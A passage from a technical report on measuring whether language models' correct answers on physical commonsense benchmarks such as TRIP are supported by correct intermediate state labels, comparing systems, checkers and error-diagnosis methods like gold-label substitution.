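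Consistency is strict in a different way, because an example automatically fails unless the model flags exactly two sentences. The 2021 baseline judges each sentence separately, so it can flag any number. Ma and colleagues found that it flagged more or fewer than two in 47.6% of the test examples. Some of those failures may reflect the form of the output more than a misunderstanding of the story.

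Later papers describe verifiability in different words. Ma and colleagues, like the footnote, specify the effects of the first sentence and the preconditions of the second. Zhang and colleagues require each conflicting sentence to have at least one non-default state and all such states to be right, but they don't distinguish preconditions from effects. *Breakpoint Transformers for Modeling and Tracking Intermediate Beliefs* requires the system to identify "all relevant physical states", which, taken literally, would rule out omissions. *What's my model inside of?* (2024) describes the official procedure as scoring only the state changes defined as relevant in the conflicting sentences. Depending on what counts as relevant, that might exclude the "functional" label in the example above.

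These differences may be only in wording, since the breakpoint paper says it follows the original evaluation exactly, but they would matter to anyone who rebuilt the score from a description. If the gold labels for sentence 2 were "powered = false" and "running = false", a system that predicted only the first would pass under the footnote's wording and fail under the breakpoint paper's.

### Rules that labels must obey

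Some checks need no gold labels. The breakpoint paper, for example, applied several kinds of rule to its stories about relatives. Some relations exclude each other, so Qiana can't be both Lisa's mother and Lisa's father. Others have an inverse, so if one woman is another's sister, the second is the first's sister. Once a story has established a relation, no later sentence can change it.

The paper summarises the results as a violation rate, the share of stories in which the labels break at least one rule. The share of individual rules that fail is much lower. With 15 rules per story, and assuming that rules fail independently, the breakpoint model's violation rate of about 26% on stories of familiar length corresponds to each rule failing 2% of the time. Its rate of nearly 98% on longer stories corresponds to about 22%.

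The violation rate is also uninformative when almost every story contains a violation. On the longer stories, the breakpoint model was 7.5 percentage points more accurate than a model that reprocessed the story for each point, yet its violation rate was slightly higher, at 97.6% against 96.2%. The share of rules broken would be a better measure for these stories.

A low violation rate doesn't show that the labels are right. A model could label every proposition "unknown" without breaking any of the rules above. It could also swap the parents throughout, making Derrick the mother and Qiana the father, without breaking a rule, unless one of the rules took account of their sex.

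Rules are harder to write for household objects than for families, because objects change. Ma and colleagues worked with texts about scientific processes, where they could assume that nothing moves after it has been destroyed. They built such constraints into their model by ruling out any sequence of events that never occurred in the training data, so the model could not produce the forbidden labels.

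When they used the same kind of layer, which scores a whole sequence of labels together, on TRIP, verifiability fell from 28.0% to 24.8%. They suggest that the implausible stories caused the drop, since the correct labels for those stories contradict each other. Their follow-up test fits this explanation, because the layer made almost no difference when they trained only on plausible stories. In the telephone example, a rule that power stays off until somebody restores it would flag "powered = false" after sentence 2 and "powered = true" before sentence 5, although both labels are right and the fault is in the story. A checker for TRIP would need more than this rule to tell a contradictory story from a contradictory set of labels.

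Rules can also be wrong. For example, "Anything that is running has power" works for a radio but not for a tap. Adding information about the particular case can help. Bourigault's verifier combines rules with stored facts about each scene, and it scored an F1 of 0.82 against human judgements of whether the stated initial state was right.

### Using a model to find wrong steps

Another language model can judge labels or written steps that no rule covers. He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* They collected 1,236 long solutions written by reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Most were to problems in mathematics, programming and science, and 147 were to general reasoning problems. They selected solutions likely to contain errors and divided each into sections, 16 on average. People with master's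 degrees or doctorates then marked which sections were wrong.

The researchers tested two kinds of checker. One was an ordinary language model prompted to list every wrong section, and the other was a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps of reasoning. A section counted as flagged by the process reward model if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average. The table shows some of the results. Recall is the share of wrong sections that a checker found, and precision is the share of its flags that were right, both averaged over the solutions.

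| Checker | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 57.2% | 37.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.9% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 30.3% | 35.0% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 32.7% | 28.4% |
| o1-preview | 27.9% | 30.6% | 27.0% |

Even the best checker missed more than 40% of the wrong sections, and most of its flags were false alarms. Models built for long reasoning did no better than the others. The prompted models got worse as the solutions got longer, and most checkers were better at spotting errors in calculation than errors in strategy. He et al. also found that three reasoning models were worse at finding errors in their own solutions than in other models' solutions. The gap was largest for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 36% lower on its own solutions.

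These models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores don't show how well current models can check. State labels may also be easier to judge than sections of a long solution, because a label such as "Telephone: powered = false after sentence 2" makes one short claim about one sentence, while a section may contain several steps that depend on earlier ones.

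### Working backwards from the answer

Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, took a less direct approach. They gave a model a question, a series of reasoning steps and the right answer, and looked for the set of true and false marks on the steps that fits best. Each possible set of marks, v, gets a score:

R(v) = P(v, y* | x, z)

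Here x is the question, z is the steps and y* is the right answer. The score is the probability that the model would write the given true-or-false marks for the steps and then the right answer. For the telephone pair, the steps might be that unplugging the telephone cuts its power and that it needs power to ring. Marking both as true should make the model more likely to continue with "Story A" than marking either as false would.

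Seven steps have 128 possible sets of marks, and each further step doubles that number. The method therefore starts from a reasonable first guess and changes one mark at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, so that the search doesn't get stuck. The main tests used 200 rounds.

One test used CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write explanations for the right answers, assumed every step was true, and then negated each one with probability one half. For a question whose answer is "salad", one altered step stated that carrots are not commonly an ingredient in salads. The table shows the share of steps that each of four small models marked correctly on 1,000 questions. The comparison column gives the best result from prompting the same model, also with access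 to the right answer.

| Model | Best prompting method | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 4 billion parameters | 69.5% | 93.5% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 59.0% | 93.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 50.7% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 53.5% | 90.3% |

Prompting the two Llama models barely beat guessing, which would score about 50%. The search did well partly because the errors were artificial, but it also worked on steps written by a model. It marked 86% of the smaller Qwen model's steps correctly, compared with 59% for prompting, and marked every step correctly in 59% of the explanations. That test compared the marks with GPT-4.1's judgments, so some of the disagreements could be GPT-4.1's mistakes.

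A more serious limitation is that the search needs the right answer. An inspector who had it would know whether the system had failed, and would need the search only to find out where. Using the system's own answer instead could mislead the inspector. If the system had wrongly picked Story B, the search would look for marks that make Story B likely, and might mark the true step about the telephone losing power as false.

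Kim and colleagues dealt with this by training a model on the marks the search had produced, so it could mark steps without the answer. They measured the accuracy of its marks on logic puzzles about invented categories, where the larger Qwen model got about 95% right. For CommonsenseQA, they reported only whether the marks helped a model correct itself. That model's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.6%, compared with 74.9% when the feedback came from ordinary prompting.

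### Checking labels in use

Someone running a pipeline on new stories has no gold labels and usually doesn't know the right answer. A rule, a person or another model has to check the labels, and each makes mistakes. Even TRIP's annotators, who labeled simple sentences using a fixed list of attributes, did not always agree.

False alarms are a particular problem because most labels are right. If 4 of the 200 entries for a story are wrong, and a checker catches 80% of wrong labels and wrongly flags 5% of right ones, it will on average flag about 3 wrong labels and 10 right ones, so about three-quarters of its flags will be false. A developer can estimate these two error rates by running the checker on stories that have gold labels, as long as they resemble the stories the system will be used on. DeepSeek-R1's trouble with its own solutions is also a reason to test whether a checker from a different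 family of models does better.

Checking fewer entries would reduce false alarms. If the inspector looked only at the 40 entries that TRIP's rule covers, the same checker would wrongly flag about 2 of them. But this works only if the system has flagged the right pair of sentences. Otherwise, the inspector will be checking labels unrelated to the conflict.

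## How often does a right answer rest on right labels?

On TRIP, the best system with a published score gives right labels for fewer than half of its right answers. The table shows results on the test set. The last column is verifiability divided by accuracy, which is the share of right answers that also have the right sentences and states.

| System | Year | Accuracy | Consistency | Verifiability | Right answers fully supported |
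|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa baseline | 2021 | 72.9% | 19.1% | 9.1% | 12% |
| Breakpoint model | 2022 | 80.6% | 53.8% | 32.4% | 40% |
| CGLI | 2022 | 94.1% | 77.3% | 28.0% | 30% |
| FCGLI-HAR | 2023 | 94.3% | 75.4% | 41.1% | 44% |

Storks and colleagues built the baseline, Ma and colleagues built CGLI, and Zhang and colleagues built FCGLI-HAR on top of CGLI. All these systems use language models that are tiny by current standards, so their scores don't reflect what current models can do. The test set is also small, so the difference in verifiability between the breakpoint model and CGLI could be due to chance.

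Some right answers are lucky guesses, because a system that guesses between two stories is right about half the time. If all of RoBERTa's wrong answers (27% of pairs) were guesses, it also guessed right on about another 27% of pairs. Excluding those, about 20% of its right answers would be supported. The same adjustment raises FCGLI-HAR's share only from 44% to 46%, so luck explains very little of the gap between right and supported answers in the later systems.

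Storks and colleagues also counted how often the baseline's right answers came with wrong intermediate predictions. On the validation set, 322 other pairs that they used to tune the system, RoBERTa picked the right story 73.6% of the time. It got the answer, the conflicting sentences and the states all right for 10.6% of pairs. It got the answer and the states right but chose the wrong sentences for another 19.9%, and got the answer and the sentences right but the states wrong for about 12%. Only the answer was right for 31.4%. So about 41% of the right answers came with right states in the sentences that conflict, but in many of those cases the detector missed the conflict between those states.

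CGLI found the right sentences four times as often as the baseline, but when it did, its labels passed the rule only 36% of the time, compared with 48% for the baseline. This is probably because the baseline found the right sentences mainly in easy stories, where the states were also easy to label. Overall, CGLI's labels were better, with an average F1 of about 74 out of 100 across the attributes, compared with about 50 for the baseline.

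The breakpoint model's row is uncertain because *Breakpoint Transformers for Modeling and Tracking Intermediate Beliefs* defines consistency as a share of the stories that the model had already judged correctly. If the 53.8% and 32.4% are shares of the stories that passed the previous test, only about 17% of right answers were fully supported. But 40% is more likely, because the paper also states that it follows the original evaluation exactly, and Zhang and colleagues compare its scores directly with the others.

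### What happens when the training reward changes

Storks and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what changes. They trained the baseline with all four parts of the loss, then left out the story-choice loss, the state losses or the conflict loss. Each cell gives accuracy, consistency and verifiability on the validation set, in per cent.

| Training | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
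|---|---|---|---|
| All four losses | 78.3 / 2.8 / 0.0 | 75.2 / 6.8 / 0.9 | 74.8 / 2.2 / 0.0 |
| No story-choice loss | 73.9 / 28.0 / 9.0 | 73.6 / 22.4 / 10.6 | 75.8 / 24.8 / 7.5 |
| No state losses | 75.2 / 17.4 / 0.0 | 71.4 / 2.5 / 0.0 | 72.4 / 9.6 / 0.0 |
| No conflict loss | 50.9 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 49.7 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 52.2 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

Removing the story-choice loss from training raised the number of pairs RoBERTa answered with full support from 3 to 34. When that loss was included, all three models found the right sentences less often than random predictions, which found them 11.3% of the time.

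The baseline's training losses may explain this. The story-choice loss rewards a higher total conflict score for the implausible story, whichever sentences the score comes from. Suppose the detector gives 0.95 to the sentence in which Ann picks up a pencil, which has nothing to do with the conflict, and close to zero to the rest of Story B. Story B's total is still higher than Story A's, so the story-choice loss is low. The conflict loss penalises this mistake, but it had only a tenth of the total weight.

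That weight doubled when Storks and colleagues removed the story-choice loss, so some of the improvement may come from the increase. They also chose each model's learning rate and length of training by its verifiability on this same validation set, which inflates the scores slightly. RoBERTa's verifiability was 10.6% here and 9.1% on the test set. But this selection also makes the zeros more convincing, because with all four losses, none of the settings they tried gave BERT or DeBERTa a single fully supported answer.

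Rewarding the right choice of story in training seems to do the most harm in a design like the baseline's, which uses the same scores to find the conflict and to choose the story. Storks and colleagues drew a broader conclusion, that training large models on high-level classification leads to inconsistent and unverifiable reasoning. But Ma and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues later rewarded the right choice too, and their systems found the right sentences for 66% to 77% of pairs.

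In the runs without state losses, accuracy reached 75.2% while verifiability was zero, so a model can answer well without producing usable labels. The zero was almost inevitable, because if training never includes an example of what "powered" means, nothing links the classifier with that name to electricity. The model may still have learned about power and stored that information in a form this test could not detect. The selection method also raised the accuracy figures somewhat, because when every setting scored zero on verifiability, Storks and colleagues kept the one with the highest accuracy.

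In 2021, a developer who wanted labels had to accept accuracy about 24 percentage points below the 97% that RoBERTa reached without producing them. CGLI narrowed the gap to about three points.

### How CGLI closed most of the gap in accuracy

For each entity and each sentence, the language model in CGLI (Coalescing Global and Local Information) receives a short question such as "where is telephone?", followed by the whole story. A tag on every word marks it as part of an earlier sentence, the current one or a later one. The numbers that represent the telephone at sentence 5 can therefore reflect the unplugging in sentence 2, which they could not do in the 2021 baseline.

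Three separate output layers use these numbers. The first predicts the states. The second joins the numbers for each possible pair of sentences (ten pairs in a five-sentence story) and picks one pair. The third averages the numbers across sentences and predicts whether the story is plausible. CGLI makes the pair and plausibility predictions separately for each entity, then averages them.

CGLI's pair layer always picks exactly one pair of sentences, so it can't make the baseline's frequent mistake of flagging one sentence or three. Ma and colleagues also credit the separate output layers and access to the whole story, but they didn't test how much each change contributed on TRIP.

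In CGLI, neither the pair layer nor the story layer receives the state predictions, so the answer doesn't depend on those labels. CGLI could reach the same answers with the state layer deleted after training. Its supported share of 30% therefore measures how often right labels accompany right answers.

### Answer first, states last

Zhang and colleagues reversed the usual order. They took the idea from dual-process theories in psychology, which hold that people often decide by fast, intuitive "heuristic" thinking and then justify the decision by slower "analytic" thinking. Their method, heuristic-analytic reasoning, starts with the choice of story and ends with the states. For Ann's telephone, the fine-tuned version would work like this:

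1. The model takes in both stories and picks Story A as the plausible one. The system then deletes Story A.
2. The model picks sentences 2 and 5 of Story B as the conflicting pair. The system deletes the other three sentences.
3. From the two sentences that remain, the model predicts that the telephone has no power after sentence 2 and has power before sentence 5.

The rationale is that predicting states is the hardest step. A story has many entities, each with many attributes, and most of them have nothing to do with the conflict. Once the system deletes the irrelevant sentences, the model has far fewer states to choose from.

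The drawback is that the system can't recover from an early mistake. If it picks the wrong story, it will draw its sentences and states from a story in which nothing is wrong. This doesn't lower the system's TRIP scores, because a pair with a wrong answer fails all three anyway. It matters more to someone trying to understand a wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on TRIP and on Tiered-ProPara, which they made from an existing collection of texts about scientific processes. Each item has two passages that mention the same thing, such as carbon dioxide. The system must choose the passage where that thing turns into something else (accuracy), find the sentence where this happens (consistency) and name what it becomes (verifiability), which is sugar in one passage about photosynthesis. The test set has 213 items.

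The experiment compared two versions of Focused CGLI (FCGLI), a modified CGLI that takes in both stories at once. One version makes all its predictions together, and the other, FCGLI-HAR, makes them in the new order.

| System | TRIP: accuracy / consistency / verifiability | Tiered-ProPara: the same |
|---|---|---|
| FCGLI | 93.7 / 66.2 / 33.8 | 94.5 / 56.7 / 36.2 |
| FCGLI-HAR | 94.3 / 75.4 / 41.1 | 95.1 / 83.6 / 57.4 |

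The gains in consistency and verifiability were statistically significant on both tests. The share of right answers that rested on right labels rose from 36% to 44% on TRIP and from 38% to 60% on Tiered-ProPara.

Most of the improvement seems to come from finding the right sentences. When FCGLI found the right pair in a TRIP story, its states passed 51% of the time, compared with 55% for FCGLI-HAR. If that rate had stayed at 51%, choosing sentences better would alone have raised verifiability from 33.8% to about 38.5%, nearly two-thirds of the gain.

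FCGLI and FCGLI-HAR trained only on TRIP's conflict-causing states, whereas CGLI trained on all the states. FCGLI also takes both stories as input together, so its higher verifiability (33.8%, against CGLI's 28.0%) may come from the filtering, the joint input or both. Its consistency was lower, at 66.2% against 77.3%, so the changes were not a clear improvement overall. The filtering doesn't confound the comparison between FCGLI and FCGLI-HAR, because both used it.

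The type of conflict matters much more than the order of the steps. Zhang and colleagues call a conflict explicit when the effect of one sentence directly contradicts the precondition of another, as with Ann's telephone. In an implicit conflict, the labels don't contradict each other but the story still defies common sense, as when Tom puts soup in the microwave and later eats cold soup. The test set divides about evenly between the two kinds.

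| FCGLI-HAR on TRIP | Accuracy | Consistency | Verifiability | Right answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit conflicts | 98.7% | 89.4% | 68.9% | 70% |
| Implicit conflicts | 89.5% | 60.3% | 11.3% | 13% |

The overall figure of 44% averages two very different results. They differ partly because Zhang and colleagues switched off the state loss for stories with implicit conflicts during training. The labels also limit what an inspector can find, because when the gold labels contain no contradiction, even the full set isn't enough to identify the conflict.

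### The same idea with prompted models

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on two larger models without training them. One was InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, and the other was LLaMA-65B, which Meta released in 2023. They compared four ways of prompting:

- Separate prompts asked for the story, the sentences and the states independently, with both stories in each prompt.
- Step-by-step prompts did the same, but included free-text reasoning before each prediction.
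- A single answer-first prompt had the model write the story, then the sentences, then the states.
- Chained prompts used the answer-first order with a shorter prompt for each step, leaving out text that earlier choices had ruled out.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Consistency | Verifiability | Right answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, separate | 70.9% | 40.7% | 7.1% | 10% |
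| InstructGPT, step by step | 75.0% | 40.7% | 10.8% | 14% |
| InstructGPT, answer first | 72.6% | 47.9% | 23.9% | 33% |
| InstructGPT, chained | 70.4% | 39.6% | 12.8% | 18% |
| LLaMA, separate | 70.4% | 42.3% | 14.8% | 21% |
| LLaMA, step by step | 74.6% | 42.3% | 19.7% | 26% |
| LLaMA, answer first | 55.6% | 44.4% | 35.2% | 63% |
| LLaMA, chained | 70.4% | 40.8% | 28.2% | 40% |

The rows for the two models are not comparable. The full prompt, most of which explained the possible states, was too long for LLaMA, so Zhang and colleagues tested that model only on explicit conflicts involving the six most common kinds of state.

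Free-text reasoning helped only a little. Zhang and colleagues found that InstructGPT mostly repeated sentences from the story when it reasoned about states. The step from "unplugged" to "no power" can hardly be broken into smaller steps, since a model either infers one from the other or doesn't.

With the answer-first prompt, 63% of LLaMA's right answers were fully supported, the highest share for any system on any version of TRIP discussed here except FCGLI-HAR on explicit conflicts. But accuracy fell from 70.4% to 55.6%, not far above guessing. The percentages fit a test of 142 pairs, on which right answers fell from 100 to 79 while fully supported ones rose from 21 to 50. Support did improve, but the share exaggerates the improvement because it also rises when a system gets fewer unsupported answers right, and would reach 100% if it got none of them right.

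Zhang and colleagues argue that a fall in accuracy is not necessarily a problem, because accuracy far above the other two scores is a sign of incoherent reasoning. That is a fair point, but a user who wants to know which story is plausible still gets more wrong answers when accuracy falls.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the long prompt lowered LLaMA's accuracy, and the order of its output supports this. LLaMA wrote its choice of story before any sentences or states, so wrong labels could not have caused a wrong choice. The prompt, however, had grown to include the explanation of the states and longer worked examples. When they split it into a chain of shorter prompts, accuracy returned to 70.4% and verifiability was still almost double that of separate prompts. For InstructGPT, though, the chain removed most of the single prompt's gains.

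On Tiered-ProPara, neither model was much better than chance at choosing the passage. Switching from separate prompts to the answer-first prompt left InstructGPT's accuracy at 54.9% but raised its verifiability from 5.2% to 20.7%. With the same switch, LLaMA's accuracy fell again, from 51.2% to 41.8%, while its verifiability rose from 1.4% to 13.1%. With the chained prompts, LLaMA's accuracy was 51.2% and its verifiability was 17.4%.

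To look for the cause of the improvement, Zhang and colleagues measured LLaMA's attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each part of the text as it writes. With the answer-first prompt, the conflicting sentences received on average 1.95 times as much attention as the other sentences while LLaMA wrote the states for TRIP, compared with 1.23 times with separate prompts. They call this more faithful attention. The difference suggests that the labels draw more on the relevant sentences, but it can't show that the answer depends on the labels, because LLaMA wrote the answer first.

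### Newer models on similar tests

There appear to be no published TRIP scores for models from 2025 or 2026, so the gap between their accuracy and verifiability on this test is unmeasured. The closest recent results come from GITA, an Italian dataset with TRIP's three levels, and its Basque translations. In *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects*, Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2026) translated GITA into standard Basque by hand, then used a language model to adapt that translation into the Western Basque dialect.

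GITA has 117 plausible and 239 implausible stories. The model judges one story at a time, instead of choosing between two as in TRIP, and only has to name the kind of state involved, from a list of 14. For Ann's telephone, "power" would be enough, whereas on TRIP it must give the state before and after. A high score on GITA would therefore be weaker evidence that the labels are good.

Bengoetxea and colleagues report accuracy for all the stories, but the other two scores only for the implausible ones. To make the shares comparable, the table below uses the percentage of implausible stories that each model recognised as implausible, calculated from the paper's separate figures for two types of story. Llama 3.1 is a 2024 model from Meta, and Latxa 3.1 is a 2025 model with extra training in Basque. Both have 70 billion parameters.

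| Model and language | Implausible stories recognised | Consistency | Verifiability | Recognised stories fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Italian | 92.1% | 65.3% | 36.4% | 40% |
| Latxa 3.1, Italian | 89.5% | 60.3% | 40.2% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1, standard Basque | 83.7% | 47.7% | 26.8% | 32% |
| Latxa 3.1, standard Basque | 81.6% | 48.1% | 30.5% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1, Western Basque | 72.0% | 35.6% | 17.6% | 24% |
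| Latxa 3.1, Western Basque | 81.2% | 46.9% | 28.0% | 35% |

These models were given only three worked examples in the prompt and had no training on the task. Their supported share in Italian was about the same as that of the best fine-tuned system on TRIP in 2023, but their labelling task was easier. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) also found that naming the physical states was the hardest part of the test for the four models it compared.

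The labels also worsened more than the answers when the language was less familiar. From Italian to Western Basque, the share of implausible stories that Llama recognised fell by about a fifth, while its verifiability fell by half. Checking only the answers would have understated how much worse the model performed. Latxa, which was trained on Basque, lost less on both measures.

Stories with two sentences swapped were harder than stories with one sentence replaced. In one swapped story, George puts a glass in the microwave and then fills it with water. In Italian, Llama's verifiability was 25.4% on swapped stories and 47.0% on stories with a replacement. A replaced sentence may contain an odd word that reveals the problem, such as "cold" for water in a running microwave, but a swapped story contains the same sentences as the plausible one.

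*Coherent Physical Commonsense Reasoning in Foundational Language Models* (Storks, 2024) adapts the three scores from text to models that judge from a video frame whether someone has followed an instruction, such as adding cut tomatoes to a bowl. The models explain their decisions by generating and answering questions about what is visible, and Storks compared having them decide before this explanation with having them decide after it.

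TRIP's stories, labels and scoring code have been public since 2021, so testing a current model on them would take little work, but its training data may include them. A convincing test would need new stories with new state labels, and labelling states by hand was the most laborious part of making TRIP.

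## Can the labels show where the reasoning went wrong?

When a system gives wrong answers, or right answers with wrong labels, its developer has to decide which part to work on. A pipeline that outputs states, conflicting sentences and an answer makes this easier, because the developer can sort the failures by which outputs were wrong.

### What each pattern of errors suggests

Storks and colleagues sorted the results of their RoBERTa baseline in this way. The percentages are shares of TRIP's 322 validation pairs.

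| Intermediate predictions | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and conflicting sentences both wrong | 31.4% | 13% | about 44% |
| States right, conflicting sentences wrong | 19.9% | 11.2% | 31.1% |
| Conflicting sentences right | 22.4% | about 2% | about 25% |

The second row shows most clearly what to fix. In 31.1% of pairs, the state labels passed TRIP's check but the conflict detector missed the conflict. Among all pairs whose state labels passed, the detector missed the conflict more than 70% of the time. In Ann's story, the system might label the telephone's power correctly but then wrongly flag sentences 3 and 5. Better state labels would do little for these pairs, so the developer should work on the detector.

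Some of these misses may have simpler causes. The baseline often flagged one sentence or three instead of two, and a rule that kept only the two highest scores might fix some of those cases without retraining. In other stories, such as those with implicit conflicts, even the correct labels don't contradict each other, so the developer may need to add attributes as well as improve the detector.

The first row is harder to interpret. If the states and the sentences are both wrong, the detector may have failed only because it received bad labels. It makes sense to repair the state classifiers first and then see whether the detector still fails. A developer who checked only answers would never have looked at the 31.4% of pairs with a right answer.

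If the sentences are right but the states are wrong, the detector probably found the conflict through the embeddings. The classifiers need work, but improving them may not change the answers.

Storks and colleagues also looked for attributes whose correct labels went unused. RoBERTa's labels for "running" were fairly good, with an F1 of 0.69, but only 26.1% of the correct ones appeared in a conflict that the system detected. Correct labels for "wet" appeared in detected conflicts more often, although the system was worse at predicting that attribute. The detector might need to make better use of "running", but a correct label can also go unused because nothing in the story conflicts with it. If Ann turns on a radio and listens to it, "running = true" is correct but doesn't help to find a conflict. A count restricted to sentences that do conflict would be more informative. Even 26.1% may not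 be especially low, since the system found the right pair of sentences in only about a quarter of stories.

Later work on TRIP fits the diagnosis that the detector was weak. After CGLI replaced the detector, consistency rose sharply and most of the remaining failures were in state prediction, which Zhang and colleagues called the bottleneck by 2023. An error breakdown describes one version of a system, and a different part may be the weakest after a repair.

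### A form for physics problems

In *World Models in Words*, Bourigault applied the same idea to much newer models and to physics problems with pictures. The paper calls each completed form, from initial state to answer, a trace. Suppose the picture shows a block on a frictionless 30-degree slope, and the question asks for its acceleration. A good trace would include these steps: the block rests on the slope and gravity pulls it down, the part of gravity along the slope accelerates it, it then speeds up as it slides down, and the answer is about 4.9 metres per second squared.

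The main test material was 200 synthetic scenes that a program generated from templates in 17 areas of introductory physics, such as collisions, circuits and lenses. Bourigault added questions from three existing collections, and each model answered either 194 or 244 examples.

The verifier checks a trace in stages, first confirming that the form is complete. It then looks for impossible initial states, such as two objects that are both touching and separated, or a temperature below absolute zero, and compares numbers with gold values where these exist. Next, it checks the change, for instance whether the acceleration points the same way as the net force. It also checks whether the answer agrees with the trace. Bourigault calls this agreement faithfulness, but in this report's terms it is consistency. The verifier can abstain if a problem doesn't specify something, such as whether there is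 friction.

To test the verifier, two people with a background in introductory physics marked 400 traces without seeing its output. They agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.72. Against their final labels, the verifier's F1 was 0.82 for initial states, 0.78 for changes, 0.91 for agreement between trace and answer, and 0.68 for units and scale. Overall, about one in six of its flags was wrong, and it missed about 22% of the errors.

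The table gives the main results for the seven models. The last column is the share of right answers whose trace failed the verifier.

| Model | Right answers | Initial state valid | Change valid | Right answers with invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 81% | 68% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 77% | 61% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 68% | 49% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60% | 65% | 47% | 33% |
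| InternVL3-78B | 58% | 63% | 44% | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 55% | 38% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 46% | 30% | 42% |

The better models had fewer invalid traces behind their right answers, but even the best had them behind nearly one in five.

These shares depend heavily on how strict the checker is. In an appendix, fixed rules alone flagged 120 errors in the output of the four closed models (Claude Opus 4.7 and the three GPT models), while rules combined with a language-model judge flagged 813. With the combined checker, those models averaged 79.1% right answers on the synthetic scenes but only 36.3% valid traces. Even if every valid trace came with a right answer, 54% of the right answers would have had invalid traces. The same four models average 27% in the table, so either the table understates the problem or the judge rejects many valid traces.

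Bourigault also sorted 1,740 invalid traces by type of error. The largest groups were wrong changes (28%) and wrong initial states (22%), followed by wrong relations between objects (15%) and wrong forces (12%). Each trace counts only under the first check it failed. Because the verifier checks states before changes, a trace with both errors counts as a state error, and we can't tell from these counts whether the model would have predicted the right change from a correct state.

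### Locating a fault by substituting gold labels

A developer can locate the error by replacing one step's output with the gold label and rerunning the rest of the system. Suppose a pipeline labels Ann's telephone "powered = true" after she unplugs it, then wrongly picks Story B. If the pipeline picks Story A once the developer changes the label to "false", the later parts work and the state label was at fault. If it still picks Story B, something later also needs repair, or the answer doesn't depend on the label.

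*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) used this method on a system that wrote captions for photographs. One part listed words for what was in the picture, a second turned the words into possible captions, and a third picked the best caption. Crowd workers corrected each part's output for 1,000 images and separately judged the final captions. Without corrections, 57.8% of captions were satisfactory. Correcting the word lists raised this to 68.0%, correcting the possible captions to 59.3%, and correcting the final choice to 73.6%. With all three corrections it reached 86.9%. The designers had expected the word lists to matter more than the final choice.

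Bourigault used two substitutions, each measured as a difference in accuracy:

State gap = accuracy with the gold initial state − accuracy with the model's own initial state

Change gap = accuracy with the gold state and gold change − accuracy with the gold state only

The paper gives both gaps, in percentage points, for five of the models:

| Model | State gap | Change gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +16 | +30 |
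| GPT-4o-mini | +8 | +20 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | +19 |
| GPT-5.5 | −7 | +1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −9 | −13 |

GPT-4o gained almost nothing from the gold state but 19 points from the gold change. Its developer should therefore work on how it predicts physical changes, because reading the picture better would help very little. Qwen2.5-VL-7B needs improvement in both. Adding its gains to its ordinary accuracy of 42% gives about 58% with the gold state and 88% with both the gold state and the gold change.

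The change gap may exaggerate the fault, because a gold label can give away part of the answer. In the block problem, a gold change that includes the equation for acceleration leaves the model little to do but arithmetic. In *Seeing is not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in a different task, judging from a photograph which stage an activity had reached. Their gold label identified the two stages that the image lay between. On photographs of objects changing state, three models averaged 29.4% without help, 86.1% with the right label and matching instructions, and 26.7% with the wrong label. But in a separate test, offering the two stages as a choice raised scores by 29.3 points, so much of the benefit came from having fewer options.

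### When gold labels make a model worse

The negative gaps for Claude Opus 4.7 are odd, because a correct description of the scene should make the problem easier. If the gaps add up in the same way, its accuracy fell from 76% to about 67% with the gold state and to about 54% with the gold change.

Bourigault suggests that the strongest models have learned to compensate for their own mistakes in reading a scene by checking their work for consistency as they go, and that a gold state in an unfamiliar format disrupts this. Bourigault doesn't test this explanation, and advises caution in using substitution on strong models.

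Nushi and colleagues had seen a similar effect in the captioning system. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the word list wrongly included "computer". Workers corrected the list, but the caption got worse because the captioning component treated a bear in glasses as unlikely and described a person instead. Correcting an early component's output can make the final result worse if a later component works well only with the usual mistakes. It is less clear how this would apply to Claude Opus 4.7, which does all the steps itself.

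A difference in the prompts could be a simpler explanation. In the ordinary condition, the model wrote out a full trace before answering. According to the appendix, when the model was given gold labels, it was told to determine the answer from the information supplied. This model scored 73.2% when it wrote a trace and 31.4% when it gave only an answer. If the gold labels replaced some of the written trace, the model may have lost more from writing less than it gained from the labels. The gold state looks very helpful when compared with the answer-only score.

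Chance may also have played a part. With 194 examples, an accuracy of 76% has a margin of error of about six points, more than the 2.5 the paper reports. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 9 points followed by one of 13, but it could easily account for GPT-4o's 2-point state gap.

The scoring can also cause a fall. In *What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?*, Xu, Li and Ma (2026) gave three models a puzzle with 16 images. The models had to find two characters, note their colours and head shapes, look these up in a pictured codebook and write two code names. The researchers kept the images and question the same, but varied whether they also supplied as text the codebook, the characters' appearances, both or neither.

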